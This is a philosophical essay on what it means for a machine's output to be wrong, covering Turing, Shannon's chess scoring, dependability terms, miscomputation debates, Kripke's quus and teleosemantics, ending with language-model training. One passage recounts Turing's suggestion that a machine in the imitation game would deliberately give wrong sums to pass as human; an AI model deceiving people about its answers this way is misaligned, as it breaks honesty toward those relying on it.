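# Whether a machine's calculation can be a mistake, and what error means for a system with a fixed objective

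## What it means to call a machine's output wrong

A computer's output can be wrong in several unrelated ways. A memory chip can fail, a programmer can mistype a line, a program can print a false sentence, and a program with no bugs can still do something its owner never wanted. Calling an output wrong means comparing it with at least one of five standards: the hardware design, the program, the goal someone wrote down, the facts, or what people wanted from the machine. One output can meet some of these standards and miss others. Philosophers of computing, reliability engineers and psychologists of human error have developed conflicting vocabularies for describing such errors.

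### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed a list of things that people said no machine would ever do, including making mistakes, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He found the claim that machines cannot make mistakes curious, and was tempted to ask whether they were any the worse for that.

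His considered reply was that the claim rests on confusing two kinds of mistake. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion can occur without any fault, when people have attached a meaning to the machine's output signals and the output is false under that meaning. For example, a machine might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. A more ordinary example is a machine that draws general conclusions from observed cases, since any method for doing that will sometimes lead to a false one.

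Philosophers who say that machines cannot err tend to be thinking of what Turing called abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions. One of his examples is a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that stops it and a lamp that lights in one position. A small table says which position follows which, and for the purposes of the mathematics the table is the machine. A real wheel can jam. The table has no entry for jamming, so the abstract wheel cannot have an error of functioning, and this follows from the definition and has nothing to do with good engineering. (Whether a physical computer that departs from its table has computed wrongly, or has merely stopped computing, is something philosophers still dispute.)

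The definition does not rule out errors of conclusion. Turing proved this for digital computers with unlimited memory. Such a computer can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions, then given a description of another machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the machine described stands in a certain simple relation to the computer, the computer will either give a wrong answer or never answer, even though no part of it has broken.

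One exchange in the same paper contains a wrong answer that may be deliberate. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is told 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds gives 105621, so the answer looks like an ordinary human slip. Turing did not comment on the discrepancy or say whether a person or a machine was answering, so a misprint is possible. But he assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and he wrote later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetical mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. On that reading, 105621 is a good move in the game even though it is the wrong sum. He thought a real mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of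 mistake.

### Objective, specification, intention and optimiser

If the machine's goal was to pass for human, we need to know that to judge its sum. Four terms help in making such judgements. The *objective* is the quantity a system is built or trained to maximise or minimise, as written down. The *specification* is everything the system is given to direct its behaviour: its program, its objective and, for a system that learns, its training data and tests. The *intention* is what the designers or users wanted the system to achieve, whether or not they wrote it down. An *optimiser* is a procedure that compares possible outputs by the objective and picks one that scores well.

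A chess program is a simple example of an optimiser. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) started from the usual rough values of the pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. Subtracting Black's total from White's gives a crude score f(P) for a position P. The simplest strategy is to list the legal moves, work out the position MP that each move M would produce, and play the move with the largest f(MP).

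A score of this kind makes error a matter of degree. Shannon remarked that solutions to such problems range in quality from best to worst, rather than being merely right or wrong. A system's *optimisation error* is how far its output falls short of the best output by its own objective.

### A toy chess program

A simplified version of this machine is enough to show how the five standards differ. The program plays White, and its owner wants to win games. The written objective for each turn is c(m) − r(m), where c(m) is the value of the piece White captures with move m and r(m) is the value of the most valuable piece Black can capture in reply. To save time, the programmer had the program look only one move ahead. It calculates c(m) as the change in the material score and plays the move with the highest c(m).

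Suppose the machine, playing White, takes a rook. If Black can take nothing back and White had no better move, the objective scores the capture as 5 − 0 = 5, and nobody would call the move wrong. But the same capture can be wrong in five ways.

A chess program playing White can take either a queen or a rook, and it is designed to take the piece with the higher value. It stores the queen's value, 9, as the binary number 1001. A memory fault turns the leading 1 into a 0, leaving 0001, which is 1. The rook's value of 5 is now higher, so the program takes the rook. This is an error of functioning in the strict sense, because the hardware has departed from its design.

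The position is the same and all the hardware, including the memory, works, but the code contains a sign error. It should score queens as 9(Q − Q′), where Q counts White's queens and Q′ counts Black's, but the programmer typed a plus instead of the minus. Removing Black's queen now lowers the score by 9, and the program again takes the rook. The machine executes the code exactly as typed, so its output is wrong relative to the program only if "the program" means the procedure the programmer intended to write.

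Nobody could tell these two cases apart by watching the board, but they could by replaying the position on a working machine, where the sign error would recur every time. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) drew the same contrast between hardware failures, which engineers treat as random, and software failures, which are systematic and persist until someone changes the design.

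**A lost queen.** The code is now correct. White's queen takes a rook that a pawn defends, and the pawn takes the queen. The program calculated 5 for winning the rook, but by its own objective the move is worth 5 − 9 = −4 once the lost queen is counted. If the best alternative was a quiet move worth 0, the optimisation error is 4 points. Shannon had warned that a material count is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, and he proposed following the captures until the position settled.

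This verdict depends on what counts as the objective and what counts as the method. If the owner had written "capture as much as possible with each move", the objective would have been c(m) alone. Losing the queen would then have been a perfect result by that objective, and the complaint would rest on what the owner wanted.

Suppose a chess program playing White prints "White is winning" whenever White is ahead in material. It takes a rook and Black cannot recapture, but Black already has a forced checkmate a few moves away. The move was not a mistake, because White had no better one, but the printed sentence is false, which makes it an error of conclusion. As Shannon pointed out, every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, even though no practical method can determine which a given position is. So the sentence is true or false even where nobody can check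 it. This assumes that "winning" means having a forced win. If the manual defines it as "ahead in material", the printed sentence is true.

**An allowed checkmate.** White takes the rook and Black replies with checkmate, which a different White move would have prevented. The objective gives White's move 5 − 0 = 5, the highest score available, because Black has nothing to capture. The hardware and code work as designed and the program chooses the highest-scoring move, but its owner loses the game. Researchers call such a gap between the written objective and the intention *misspecification*.

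Shannon's full formula avoids this problem by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together, so that losing the king outweighs any capture. With that term in the objective, the fatal capture is worth 5 − 200 = −195, but a program that calculates only c(m) still takes the rook. The owner's change to the objective has turned the same move on the same board from a case of misspecification into an optimisation error.

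| Variant | Standard it fails | Who or what sets that standard | How to find the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped bit | Hardware design | The manufacturer | Read the memory |
| Sign error | The program, as a procedure | The programmer | Compare the code with the design |
| Lost queen | The written objective | The owner, in writing | Work out Black's best reply |
| "White is winning" | The facts | The rules of chess, given a meaning for "winning" | Analyse the position |
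| Allowed checkmate | The intention | The owner, perhaps never in writing | Ask the owner |

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable systems use three terms to trace a bad output back to its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause, or judged cause, of the error.

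In the case of the flipped bit, the fault might be a burst of radiation that hits the memory. The error is the stored 1 where a 9 should be. The failure occurs when the program takes the rook when it could have taken the queen. If Black's queen never comes within reach, the error stays in memory but causes no failure. If taking the queen would have allowed Black to checkmate, the corrupted memory saves the game, and the machine does what its owner wanted even though it is broken by the standard of its hardware design.

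The profession does not use these words consistently. Khlaaf follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the order is error, fault, failure. An error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is how that error appears in the software, so the error behind the misplaced plus sign can be the programmer's keystroke. For Avižienis and colleagues, the plus sign itself is a fault, dormant until a position comes up in which it matters.

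They also judge correct service by the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do, and do not treat the written specification as final. If a system complies with its specification but delivers something its users find unacceptable, it has failed, and the fault lies in the specification. The allowed checkmate is therefore a failure in the full engineering sense. They admit that failures judged this way "can be subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognise one only from its consequences.

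Khlaaf objects to AI developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. Safety engineers ask separately whether the system harms anyone, because what the developers intended can itself cause harm.

### Slip and mistake

Psychologists sort human errors by comparing what a person did with what the person meant to do. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a *slip* as an action that the person did not intend. In one example, a driver sets out for the fish store, follows the more familiar route home out of habit, and arrives without fish. The plan was sound, but the driver failed to carry it out. Norman did not count errors in setting goals, making decisions or solving problems as slips.

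James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls it a *mistake* when the action goes as planned but the plan was inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake. (Confusingly, Avižienis and colleagues use "mistake" for a developer's unintended action, which is roughly a slip, and "bad decision" for an intended action that turns out wrong.)

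The distinction works well for the people behind the toy program. The programmer made a slip in typing a plus for a minus, and the owner made a mistake in choosing material as the objective. The decision to calculate only c(m) is harder to classify, because looking further ahead takes time and the shortcut may have been sensible. Avižienis and colleagues class faults that come from such trade-offs as deliberate, and they note that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

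Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes applies to the program itself only if the program has something that deserves to be called a plan of its own. The flipped bit resembles a slip, in which a sound procedure is badly carried out, and the lost queen resembles a mistake, in which a short-sighted plan is carried out faithfully. But Reason first asks whether there was a prior intention to act, and if there was none, he does not count the action as an error. His 1990 definition, which the medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, also leaves out failures due to chance, and that would exclude a bit flipped by radiation.

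### Whose failure it is

The sources also assign blame differently. Turing attributed errors of conclusion to the machine, even though people supply the meaning that makes its output false. Shannon listed "freedom from errors" among a chess machine's advantages over human players, and blamed any remaining errors on deficiencies of the program. Avižienis and colleagues class faults in code and specifications as human-made, which traces the blame beyond the program to a developer or an organisation.

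The flipped bit is the easiest of the five failures to attribute to the machine, though a toaster can break down in the same sense. The allowed checkmate is the hardest, because the machine did everything it was told to do. Which of these failures belong to the machine, and which to the people who built it, wrote its objective or read its output?

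## Philosophical arguments on whether a physical machine can compute wrongly

Unlike Turing's abstract wheel, a physical computer can depart from its table, and philosophers disagree about what happens when it does. Some say the machine *miscomputes*, meaning that it performs a computation but does so wrongly. Others say that it has broken down, or that it has correctly computed something nobody asked for. The dispute is over whether a computation itself can be wrong, or whether every error lies in the hardware or with the people who build and use it.

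### Five ways to miscompute

Piccinini (2015) wrote in *The Importance of Miscomputation* that, as far as he knew, he was the first philosopher to raise the issue. On his *mechanistic* theory of computation, a digital computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. A digit is a physical state, such as a voltage within some range, that the mechanism processes as a unit. "Function" here means proper function, what the mechanism should do. Anything with a proper function can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump, so the theory allows for computers that compute wrongly. Piccinini thinks any good theory of computation must do the same.

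Piccinini's book *Physical Computation* (2015) distinguishes five notions of miscomputation. Dewhurst lists them in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020) before arguing against them. A pocket calculator can illustrate all five.

1. Relative to the designer's intentions: the engineer wants a calculator that adds, but draws a circuit that does something else.
2. Relative to the blueprint: the drawing is right, but the factory crosses two wires.
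3. Relative to what the factory built: a sound calculator leaves the factory, and a component fails a year later.
4. Through incorrect programming: someone writing a program for the calculator types a plus for a minus.
5. Through incorrect usage: a customer types 2 + 3 × 4, expecting 20, and gets 14 because the calculator multiplies first.

Piccinini counts all five items on the list as miscomputation, although the first three are standards to compare the calculator with and the last two are causes, namely people who made a mistake.

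In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero sorted errors by the stage of a system's production at which they arise. They found that "malfunction", as philosophers of technology normally use the word, covers only one type of miscomputation. Primiero's later work uses five levels, which *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science* (2025) lists as functional specification, design specification, algorithm design, algorithm implementation and algorithm execution. The higher levels concern what the system is for, and the lowest concerns the physical machine running the program.

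Errors can enter a short program for calculating factorials at different levels. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The program returns 1 if its input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. If someone specifies the program for fractions as well as whole numbers, an input of 2.5 leads to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on, without ever reaching 0. If the algorithm adds where it should multiply, an input of 3 gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. A programmer can also make a mistake when writing a correct algorithm in a programming language, and a memory chip can fail while a correct program runs.

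Fresco and Primiero call the memory failure an error of functioning, or *operational malfunction*, and the others errors of design. They take the term "error of functioning" from Turing but replace his "error of conclusion" with errors of design, which they attribute to a producer. In their view, the system itself makes only errors of functioning.

### Whether software can malfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) ask whether a program can malfunction in the way that a screwdriver or a camera can. They separate a *type*, such as a model of camera, from its *tokens*, the individual cameras. A token *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type. For example, a car's starter motor dysfunctions if it has a few missing teeth and starts the engine on most mornings but not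 all. A token *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that normal tokens of its type do not have. A film camera misfunctions if it takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hands.

A whole type can misfunction too, if comparable types do the same job without the same harm. Floridi and colleagues discuss an oven that cooked food well but scorched the kitchen floor because it was sold without an adequate heat shield. In their view, exhaust fumes did not make ordinary cars misfunction as long as no comparable car could avoid them. As cleaner cars become available at similar cost, the same fumes may start to count as a misfunction.

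Floridi and colleagues conclude that software tokens can neither dysfunction nor misfunction, and that software types can misfunction only under narrow conditions. Their argument relies heavily on defining dysfunction as a token performing worse than one can expect of its type. Every copy of the toy chess program contains the same sign error, so no copy performs worse than one can expect of its type. If only one copy plays badly, the likely cause is the hardware it runs on. The sign error is a design fault, for which they hold the designer responsible.

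This result depends on the choice of type. They allow that if every camera of some model failed to take pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the chess program with the sign error dysfunctions compared with chess programs in general. So the claim that software never dysfunctions holds only if we compare copies of the same code.

In a more recent reply, *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the case for treating every software failure as either a hardware failure or a design error rests on two presuppositions about software and its makers, one of which they call "complete control". They also point out that this view would make software engineers responsible for more than the makers of other artefacts are. It is fair to question complete control, because a programmer normally relies on code that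 strangers wrote, including the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions. A program that fails may have hundreds of designers, none of whom decided how the whole would behave.

### A damaged gate that changes its rule

Dewhurst works within Piccinini's mechanistic theory and concludes that nothing is ever a miscomputation. The first half of his argument concerns design errors, among which he includes users' mistakes. A computing mechanism has no access to its designer's intentions. It transforms digits according to the rules its structure and program give it, without understanding either the digits or the rules. If the factory crosses two wires, the calculator either computes nothing or computes whatever its actual wiring makes it compute. The mistake is the designer's, manufacturer's, programmer's or user's, so Dewhurst rejects four of Piccinini's five notions of miscomputation.

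The remaining case is damage to a machine that once worked. Some damage stops computation. A computer on fire, for example, has not miscomputed, because it no longer computes. Cases are harder when the damaged machine still turns inputs into outputs. Dewhurst's example is a logic gate, a small circuit that takes two binary inputs and gives one binary output. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

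Suppose that 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, and that a logic gate outputs 5 volts whenever its two input voltages add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 7 volts, it is an AND gate. Wear then lowers the threshold to 3 volts.

| Inputs | Sum of voltages | Intact gate, threshold 7 V (AND) | Worn gate, threshold 3 V (OR) | Do the outputs differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
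| 0, 0 | 0 V | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 5 V | 0 | 1 | **Yes** |
| 1, 0 | 5 V | 0 | 1 | **Yes** |
| 1, 1 | 10 V | 1 | 1 | No |

In the two marked rows the worn gate outputs 1 where the designer wanted 0, and most people would call that a miscomputation. Dewhurst disagrees. For a component to follow a rule, he argues, is only for it to respond causally according to its own physical structure. The worn gate does this as faithfully as the intact one did. Its structure used to embody AND and now embodies OR, so an output of 1 for the inputs 0 and 1 is the correct result of the rule it now follows. He is happy to call the gate a malfunctioning component, but he denies that it computes wrongly. (In 2014 he had thought otherwise about damage of this kind.)

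The gate may be drawing normal power and running at a normal temperature. Its only fault is that it outputs 1 for mixed inputs, and that is a fault only because the gate should compute AND. If we cannot describe the malfunction without naming the computation the gate should perform, it seems odd to call the gate a malfunctioning component but insist that the malfunction is not computational.

Dewhurst allows one possible exception, for *semantic* theories of computation, which he rejects. These theories require a computer to represent something, so a fault that makes it misrepresent its surroundings might count as a miscomputation.

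### What a machine computes and what it should compute

Two years earlier, Tucker (2018) had proposed in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that these are separate questions. On this account, what a machine computes depends only on its internal physical organisation, including what it would do with inputs it never receives. What it should compute depends at least partly on things outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or a role in a larger system. A machine miscomputes when it computes one function but should compute another.

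Two physically identical gates could both have a threshold of 3 volts, even though one was made for a socket that needs OR and the other is a worn AND gate. Tucker's theory implies that both compute OR but only the worn gate miscomputes, a difference that no measurement inside the gates would reveal.

Tucker complains that other philosophers forget that "to miscompute is to compute". If a machine's battery breaks, the machine fails to do its job, but it doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing anything. A theory of miscomputation therefore has to account for what a machine is computing when it miscomputes, and Tucker thinks this is hard to do with Piccinini's theory.

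In correspondence, Piccinini had suggested using a working machine of the same kind to determine which digits a broken machine's voltages represent. Tucker tests this on a machine that should treat anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1, and should output 0 when both inputs are 1. A damaged version no longer distinguishes 3 volts from 6. Given two inputs of 6 volts, it outputs 3 volts. Under the working machine's groupings, it has turned 1 and 1 into 0, which is correct. But the damaged machine treats 6 volts and 3 volts as the same digit, so Tucker says that it has turned 0 and 0 into 0. The machine is miscomputing because it groups the voltages wrongly.

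The borrowed groupings give an even worse result for a machine whose output has jammed at 2 volts. They imply that it computes 0, although its inputs have no effect on its output. Tucker would say that it computes nothing. One could rule out such cases by requiring the machine to still have the right general kind of structure, but the 6-volt case would remain.

Tucker admits that if internal organisation is enough for computation, as his theory holds, then solar systems probably compute, even though nobody designed them to and there is nothing they should be computing. He offers readers who find this unacceptable a compromise, in which a system computes only if it has the proper function of computing, but its internal structure alone determines which function it computes.

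### What is left of the dispute

In a brief reply to Tucker, Dewhurst allows that a mismatch between actual and proper function explains what people usually call miscomputation. He would still reserve the word "computation" for the actual function, and he suspects that Tucker might agree.

They therefore agree on nearly everything about the worn gate: it was an AND gate, it now computes OR, people wanted AND, and nothing inside it records what they wanted. Whether to call the result a miscomputation is mostly a choice of vocabulary. Dewhurst makes his choice for a practical reason: a programming error and a worn component need different diagnoses and repairs, so using one word for both could mislead an engineer. But a word can be useful even if it covers problems that need different remedies, as "illness" is for doctors.

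Some disagreements remain even after both sides agree on terms. If an engineer intends a machine to compute one function but builds it to compute another, Tucker holds that the machine miscomputes, while Dewhurst holds that the engineer made a mistake. Tucker's definition also implies, oddly, that the worn gate miscomputes in all four rows of the truth table, including the two where its output is right, because its behaviour there still comes from a structure it should not have. Someone who judges each output separately would find fault with only two rows.

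Both accounts fit lasting damage better than a temporary fault. Suppose radiation strikes a working AND gate, causing it to output 1 for the inputs 0 and 1 once before it works normally again. Dewhurst could say that the gate's structure changed for an instant, during which it correctly followed a different rule. But if every surprising output can count as following a new rule, no output could break a rule, and "computing correctly" would mean only that the gate obeyed the laws of physics.

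Tucker excludes such cases by assuming that a machine always behaves as its structure disposes it to. He considers this harmless because any good theory must also explain miscomputation in machines that do behave this way. To cover the temporary fault, he would need to add that the gate kept its AND structure throughout but briefly failed to behave as an AND gate. He would then have to describe what the gate does under normal conditions, and someone would have to decide which conditions are normal.

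### Kripke's adding machine

Saul Kripke had argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that no physical fact about a machine could decide this. His argument begins with a person. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 57 + 68, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*, which Kripke defined as follows:

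x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus, 5 is the answer that agrees with her past meaning. The sceptic accepts her arithmetic but asks what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer she *should* give.

Kripke rejected the obvious answer that she was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. The sceptic asked what she ought to say, and a disposition only determines what she will say. Her dispositions are also finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, whereas addition covers all numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, but nobody concludes that she means a function with those mistakes built in.

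Two people can agree about every wire in a machine and still disagree about which function it computes. An electronic adder that handles numbers of eight binary digits, from 0 to 255, gives 125 for 57 + 68. For 200 + 100 it gives 44, because 300 needs a ninth digit, which the adder drops, leaving 300 − 256 = 44. One person may say that the machine adds and has run out of digits. Another may say that it correctly computes a different function, addition modulo 256, in which results start again from 0 after 255.

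More generally, the adder accepts 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of numbers, and infinitely many functions agree on all of those pairs but differ on larger ones. We could add circuitry for larger numbers in many ways, some of which would produce a machine that gives 5 for every sum beyond the old limit. To say which extension is right, we must already know which function the machine computes, so we can't identify that function by asking what the machine would do with more circuitry.

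The possibility of breakdown raises a separate problem, even for small numbers. If a machine outputs 5 for 57 + 68, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. If it outputs 125, it may be a working adding machine or a broken quus machine. Saying that it would add "if it were working properly" does not help, because working properly, for an adding machine, includes giving the correct sums. Kripke remarked that a designer might even have planned to exploit melting wires or slipping gears, so that what one person calls a malfunction is what another wanted. He concluded that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer had in mind and is not a property of the machine as a physical object.

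In 2015 a reader asked Piccinini how miscomputation differed from Kripke's rule-following problem. Piccinini replied that Kripke was talking about people who follow rules, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers, though he saw a connection worth exploring. This contrast is too sharp, because Kripke also discussed machines in the book that presents the problem, and Kripke's conclusion about malfunction is close to Piccinini's view that a computer needs a proper function.

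Jeff Buechner developed the argument in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), where he used it against *functionalism*, the theory that mental states are defined by their roles, much as the states of a program are. He argued that to say which program a brain runs, one must ignore its breakdowns, which can't be identified without already knowing which program it should be running. In a 2018 paper, Buechner applied the same reasoning to ordinary computers and argued that it threatens the standard view of them as physical machines that perform computations.

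### Replies to Kripke and Buechner

A fairly easy answer to the problem of finiteness is to accept that physical machines compute only finite functions. On this view, the adder computes one table with 65,536 rows, and people describe it as addition over all numbers for convenience. A logic gate's table has only four rows, so an engineer can test them all. The drawback of this answer is that, strictly speaking, no physical machine adds.

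Jerry Fodor answered differently in *A Theory of Content* (1990), arguing that every science idealises. Physicists use a gas law that treats molecules as points, without first working out everything else that would be true if molecules were points. An engineer can likewise explain the adder as a row of stages, each of which adds two binary digits and a carry and passes any new carry to the next stage. More stages of the same kind would add longer numbers. A quus machine would need extra circuitry to detect numbers of 57 or more, and the adder has none.

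This is a good reason to say that the machine *does* add, within its limits, but it gives no reason to say that it *should*. If a factory set out to make quus machines but forgot the extra circuitry, it would produce exactly the same adders, and all of them would be defective.

When Tucker posted a draft of *Miscomputing Individualistically* for comment, discussion returned to how far a device's physical structure alone determines what it computes. Piccinini objected that one can group a device's physical states into digits in indefinitely many ways, and asked how Tucker could choose one grouping without looking outside the device. Tucker's theory groups together states whose differences don't affect how the device responds. Marcin Miłkowski raised the related problem that the same gate can compute AND if high voltage stands for 1 and OR if high voltage stands for 0. Tucker answered that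 these are two notations for the same computation.

The worn gate partly supports Tucker. Swapping the labels turns "an AND gate became an OR gate" into "an OR gate became an AND gate", but under either labelling the gate's behaviour has changed, and only when one input is high and the other is low. Its behaviour doesn't determine whether the change was damage or a repair.

The standard of correctness has to come from outside the gate, and Kripke, Piccinini and Tucker all look for it there. The designer is the natural source, but Kripke's sceptic can then ask what makes the designer mean plus and not quus. A written specification does not settle the question, because it is a finite string of symbols that somebody has to interpret. Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, appeals to a community whose members accept someone as an adder if her answers match theirs often enough.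 The same community could provide the standard for a machine. Ruth Millikan appealed instead to natural selection, which can give a biological mechanism a purpose without anyone intending it.

Even a complete answer to the sceptic would not settle which standard to apply when standards conflict. Tucker notes that if two people intend the same device to compute different functions, it may miscompute relative to one person's intention but not the other's. Similarly, Dewhurst says that a computer infected with a virus malfunctions from its owner's point of view, even though the virus works exactly as its author wanted.

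The eight-bit adder raises the same choice. If its data sheet specifies addition modulo 256, then 44 is the correct output for 200 + 100, and the chip is not faulty. But a shopkeeper who uses it to add those numbers for a bill gets the wrong total. Kripke's argument explains why examining the chip could not settle whether 44 is a mistake, but it does not establish whether to judge the output by the data sheet or the bill.

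## Philosophical arguments on what gives an output a meaning it can get wrong

If a shopkeeper's adding chip gives 44 for 200 + 100, the total is wrong only because she reads the output as a sum of money. If nobody read it as a number, it would be a pattern of high and low voltages, which is neither true nor false. Turing's errors of conclusion also depend on meaning, which he assumed people supply. But nobody seems to have assigned meanings to a person's thoughts, so philosophers of mind have looked for something else that could give a state its meaning. Their main difficulty has been explaining how such a state can be false.

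### Why causes alone leave no room for error

The crudest theory is that a mental state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a counterexample. Cats usually cause Joan to believe that a cat is present, but one day a small fox causes the same belief. We want to say that Joan is mistaken. But the fox is now among the causes of her belief, so the theory implies that she believes a cat or a small fox is present, and she is right. The same would be true of any other animal that fooled her. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after Jerry Fodor's discussion of it. Every new cause adds an "or" to what the state means, so the state can never be false. Dewhurst's treatment of the worn logic gate has a similar consequence.

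Philosophers call what happened to Joan *misrepresentation*. It is possible only if some causes of a state fix its meaning and others merely trigger it. Many philosophers distinguish these two kinds of cause by appealing to proper function. If natural selection or learning gave a brain state the function of responding to cats, the state keeps that function even when it responds to a fox.

### Bacteria, monkeys and frogs

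In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. One thing indicates another only if the other is there, so nothing can indicate falsely. But something can have the *function* of indicating and fail to indicate, and Dretske proposed that to represent something is to have the function of indicating it.

Dretske then raised a difficulty for his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria that live where there is no oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The tiny magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic north. Giving the bacteria a light sensor as well would not help, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic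 north or dim light". Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no finished list of cues that its state could represent instead. But senses that work without learning could then never misrepresent, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement in its general form.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on how other parts of a system, or other animals, use it. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (the usual name for theories of this family) illustrates this with monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by climbing trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive, so a leopard alarm is false when there is no leopard. Most alarms could be false, as long as the true ones helped the listeners'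 ancestors often enough to explain why monkeys still respond.

Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about frogs, which flick their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the signal from the frog's visual system means that food is present, because catching food made the response worth having. Neander holds that it means something small, dark and moving is present, because the frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. So if a frog swallows a lead pellet, the signal was false according to Millikan and true according to Neander. In Neander's view the signal can still be false, as when a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand.

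In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Neander explained why such disputes are hard to settle. Suppose a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them climb to higher ground with richer summer pasture, which makes them healthier and helps them reproduce. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, so we can't identify a single one of them as its function by asking what it was selected for.

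### Dennett's coin machine

Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) applies the idea of function to a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into state Q. The machine follows the laws of physics in both cases. Only the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine make it a detector of quarters and make accepting a slug a mistake.

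Someone then moves the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters. Vending machines can't tell the two coins apart.

| Coin inserted | Physical response | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in Panama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US quarter | Accepts | Correct | **Error** |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | Accepts | **Error** | Correct |
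| Slug | Accepts | **Error** | **Error** |

Two of the three verdicts have changed even though the machine's insides are the same. Dennett also asks when the verdicts change. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it is right the first time it accepts one. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once people put the machine to use.

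When Dennett brought up the coin machine in a discussion, Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only *derived* meaning, which comes from the people who make and use them, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replied with a story about a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Dennett argued that if the robot's states have only derived meaning because it exists to serve its owner, then so do ours, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes. He concluded that when two readings of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about what the state means, even for people.

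One can object to the comparison because the robot's owner has purposes to pass on to the robot, while natural selection has none. Dennett conceded that it is awkward to derive our meaning from genes that mean nothing themselves. But his account of the machine doesn't depend on his account of people, so Fodor could accept every verdict in the table.

### What training selects for

Developers train a large language model instead of writing its rules by hand. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. In pre-training, developers show it stretches of existing text, and it estimates the probability of each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The *loss* measures how badly it predicted, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and argues that training gives the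 weights functions, which depend on their role in reducing the loss.

Even if training gives a model a function, it is not obvious which one. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" because Sydney appears more often than Canberra in its training text.

| Possible function | What sets the standard | Verdict on "Sydney" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue text | The training text | Correct |
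| Satisfy raters | The people who rank the answers | Correct, if they also believe it |
| State what is true | The facts | Wrong |

Pre-training by itself mainly supports the first row. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify a function in pre-training that concerns particular things in the world. Under a teleosemantic theory, a model's outputs can be about those things only if there is such a function.

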